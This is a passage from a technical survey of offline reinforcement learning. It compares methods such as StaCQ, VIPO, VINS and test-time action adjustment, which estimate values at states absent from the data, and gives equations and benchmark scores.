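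In continuous environments, their algorithm StaCQ has to estimate reachability. It trains an inverse model $I$, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another, and a forward model $f$, which predicts the next state. It counts $\hat s$ as reachable from $s$ if

$$\big\lVert f\big(s, I(s,\hat s)\big) - \hat s\,\big\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

so no coordinate of the predicted state may miss by more than $\epsilon$. Both models learn from the same transitions, and both could overlook a thin wall between two nearby positions. Passing the test shows only that the models agree.

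The practical algorithm also differs from the theory. It computes its targets using the state that the forward model predicts will follow the policy's own action, and only a penalty keeps that predicted state near a recorded one.

On nine locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, StaCQ scored a total of 813.4, compared with 692.6 for IQL. On six ant-maze datasets, IQL scored higher, with 378.0 to StaCQ's 309.6. Most of that gap came from the medium-sized mazes, where StaCQ's scores varied widely between runs. A one-step version of StaCQ scored 757.5 on the locomotion datasets but only 183.8 on the mazes, where stitching matters more.

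### Transitions from a learned model

A model of the dynamics can also generate transitions from states that are not in the data. A learned model might predict what happens on walking north from E, which would give $Q(E,\text{north})$ an equation, but any error in the prediction would carry over into the equation. Existing methods limit the effect of such errors by simulating only a few steps at a time from recorded states, and by lowering the values of simulated states and actions. Sims and colleagues showed that these short simulations also create new edge states where they stop.

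Modhe, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations*, start some simulated runs from unrecorded states. They create each one by moving a recorded state a short way in the direction that raises or lowers its Q-value fastest, then measure how much several dynamics models disagree about what happens next. They keep the new state only if the disagreement falls in the middle half of the range for recorded states. More disagreement suggests that the models are unreliable there, and less suggests that the state is too similar to the data.

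The method assumes that the models' disagreement tracks their true error, which it did in a test on a simulated robot hand. It also assumes that a small change to a state's coordinates gives a possible state. The benchmark results were poor. On one walking dataset, the method scored 70.9, compared with 32.1 for COMBO, the model-based method it extends, but the researchers had tuned their settings on that dataset. With the same settings, it did worse than their own run of COMBO on 8 of 12 datasets. They did not compare it with an in-sample method. One such method, IQL, scored 73.9 in other papers on the dataset used for tuning.

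The simulated states also lowered the average Q-value on recorded data. Modhe and colleagues suggest that this added pessimism may explain the improvement where there was one. If so, the simulated states helped mainly by lowering the value estimates.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VIPO*, try to improve the model itself by requiring it to agree with values learned from the data. They estimate the behaviour policy's value function twice, once from recorded transitions ($V_d$) and once from the model's predictions ($V_m$). They then train the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

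$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log P_\theta(s',r|s,a)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\big(V_d(s_0)-V_m(s_0)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term fits the recorded transitions. The second penalises small errors that add up over many steps to give the wrong value. It uses $V_d$ as a reference, but $V_d$ also has gaps. The paper's tabular definition assigns a value of 0 to any state with no recorded exit, so room E has a value of 0 and $V_d(D)$, the average over the wanderer's two departures, is $(0.81 + 0)/2 = 0.405$. A model that correctly predicted a door from E to C, with the agent going through it, would give 0.81 and incur a penalty.

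VIPO reduced the model's average prediction error from 0.173 to 0.121 on held-out transitions, but these came from the same datasets, so the result does not show how accurate the model is at unvisited states. A separate test removed increasing amounts of data around 1,000 recorded points. VIPO's uncertainty estimate rose steadily as more data were removed, while an earlier method's hardly changed. An uncertainty estimate that rises where data are missing is useful, but the test did not measure how accurate the model's predictions were there.

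Chen and colleagues use VIPO to supply the model for existing methods. MOBILE penalises simulated transitions when its models give different Bellman targets, and LEQ makes pessimistic value estimates from simulated runs. The table averages the scores published by Chen and colleagues and by Hepburn and colleagues for the datasets that appear in both papers. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour.

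| Method | Source of Bellman targets | Nine locomotion datasets | Four ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Recorded states, with untried actions lowered | 77.5 | Not reported |
| IQL | Recorded states and actions | 77.0 | 59 |
| StaCQ | Reachable recorded states | 90.4 | 54 |
| MOBILE | Simulated transitions | 96.7 | 0 |
| MOBILE with VIPO | Simulated transitions | 100.8 | Not reported |
| LEQ | Simulated transitions | Not reported | 71 |
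| LEQ with VIPO | Simulated transitions | Not reported | 83 |

The locomotion results support going beyond the recorded actions, although MOBILE had already achieved most of VIPO's lead over IQL. These tasks have smooth dynamics and repetitive movements, which probably makes them easy to model. The maze results are less consistent. MOBILE never reached a goal, while LEQ outperformed IQL. These scores vary greatly between runs and come from separate papers whose setups may differ. In an even larger maze, replacing LEQ's model with VIPO's reduced the success rate from 55.8% to 26.5%.

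The study of long tasks, which used up to a billion transitions, also tested both kinds of target without a dynamics model. IQL used only recorded actions in its targets, while SAC+BC used the learned policy's actions and kept them close to the data. SAC+BC did better in the humanoid maze and about equally well on the other three tasks, so allowing untried actions into the targets didn't solve the problem of long tasks or make it much worse.

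### Values that fall with distance from the demonstrations

In imitation learning, a value at an unvisited state may be useful even if it is wrong. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, deliberately assign low values to states near the demonstrations but not on them. Their reasoning is that the expert would probably have visited such a state if it were better. If $\hat s$ is the demonstrated state closest to $s$, they want

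$$V(s) \approx V^{\text{expert}}(\hat s) - \lambda\,\lVert s-\hat s\rVert.$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and a car is one metre off the road, level with a point on the road that is ten steps from the goal, so $V^{\text{expert}}(\hat s) = -10$. With $\lambda = 4$ per metre, the car's estimated value is −14. Steering back to half a metre gives about −12 and drifting out to 1.5 metres gives −16, so the car steers back. The true value at one metre might be −11, if recovery takes one extra step. The penalty makes the estimate less accurate but still favours steering back to the road.

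Their algorithm, VINS, trains $V$ on the demonstrations with TD. It also adds random noise to demonstrated states and trains $V$ at these noisy states towards the values the formula gives. A dynamics model, trained on the demonstrations alone, predicts the next state for each action. The policy then searches the actions near the cloned action and picks the one whose predicted next state has the highest value.

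Luo and colleagues prove that this policy stays close to the demonstrations if some small correction always brings the agent nearer to them. This assumption rules out cases such as falling off a cliff. The proof also assumes that the cloned policy is accurate on the demonstrated states and that the model is accurate around them. The latter is hard to ensure when the demonstrations contain no mistakes for the model to learn from.

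The experiments used a simulated robot arm, with no interaction during training. The table shows success rates for picking up or pushing an object, with 100 or 200 demonstrations.

| Method | Pick, 100 | Pick, 200 | Push, 100 | Push, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 66.8% | 82.0% | 37.3% | 51.3% |
| VINS | 75.7% | 84.0% | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| VINS without lowered values | 48.5% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 38.7% |
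| VINS with the true dynamics | 76.3% | 87.0% | 48.7% | 63.8% |

Without the lowered values, the method still learned from Bellman targets and used a dynamics model, but it did much worse than behavioural cloning. TD on the demonstrations alone therefore gave misleading values at states near them. The improvement came from the added assumption that those states have lower values, and it was largest when demonstrations were scarce. Knowing the true dynamics helped further, especially on the pushing task.

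VINS penalises unfamiliar states, whereas CQL penalises unfamiliar actions. Luo and colleagues argue that this difference is essential for recovery, because an agent that has left the demonstrations may need an action the expert never took. Their random perturbations suit states described by positions and joint angles. They note that adding noise to camera pixels may not make sense, and suggest perturbing a learned representation instead.

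### Using the value function at test time

Even if every Bellman target stays within the data, the policy may reach new states when it runs. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) examined whether the value function or the policy limits performance there. They trained the value function first and then the policy, and separately varied the amount of data for each. If extra data for the value function improves performance, poor values were a limit, but if only extra data for the policy helps, the learner was not making full use of the values it had. The main comparison covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

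How a policy was derived from the values often mattered more than how the values were learned. AWR, the weighted cloning that IQL uses, can only imitate recorded actions. DDPG+BC instead moves the policy's action in the direction that increases Q, with a cloning term to keep it near the data. It matched or outperformed AWR in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL's values on a walking task with varied exploratory data, it scored 191 and AWR scored 99. The Q-function's slope therefore contained useful information about actions outside the data.

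This also casts doubt on Hepburn and colleagues' explanation for StaCQ's results, which was that AWR probably gave IQL its advantage in the ant mazes. In Park and colleagues' version of a large ant maze, IQL's values gave a score of 12 with AWR and 17 with DDPG+BC.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues studied where policies make mistakes. They trained IQL agents offline on six tasks and then let them continue learning in the environment. They measured how far each agent's actions were from an expert's on training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states the agent itself visited. In many environments, further training reduced only the error on the agent's own states. This error was also the best predictor of performance. The error is an imperfect measure because an agent may choose a good action that differs from the expert's.

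The obvious remedy is to collect data from more states. In two environments, noisier data generally gave better results, even though the recorded actions were worse. Noisier data contains more transitions out of states near the expert's path, so more of the states that the policy reaches have their own Bellman equations.

Without new data, the learner can use the value function while the policy runs. Park and colleagues take the policy's proposed action and adjust it before acting:

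$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The Q-function stays fixed, and $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose $Q(s,a) = c - (a-0.6)^2$ at some unvisited state, and the policy proposes $a = 0.2$. The slope there is 0.8, so with $\beta = 0.25$ the action moves to 0.4, closer to the best action of 0.6. The constant $c$ doesn't affect the slope, so the action moves by the same amount even if $c$ makes the value far too high or too low.

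This adjustment improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. A variant that kept updating the policy's weights during the run also helped. The Q-function must therefore have contained information at test time that the policy had not learned. Some of the improvement may have come from familiar states, because the method adjusts every action and AWR often leaves room for improvement there too. The new states were probably close to recorded ones, so the result is weak evidence about values far from the data.

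Another experiment suggests where such generalisation comes from. Park and colleagues cloned goal-reaching behaviour in a large ant maze using two descriptions of the ant's position. Each description could be converted exactly into the other, so they contained the same information. The two cloned policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states, but one chose much better actions at the states the agent reached and performed much better. Cloning uses no Bellman equation, so the difference must have come from how the network generalised from each description.
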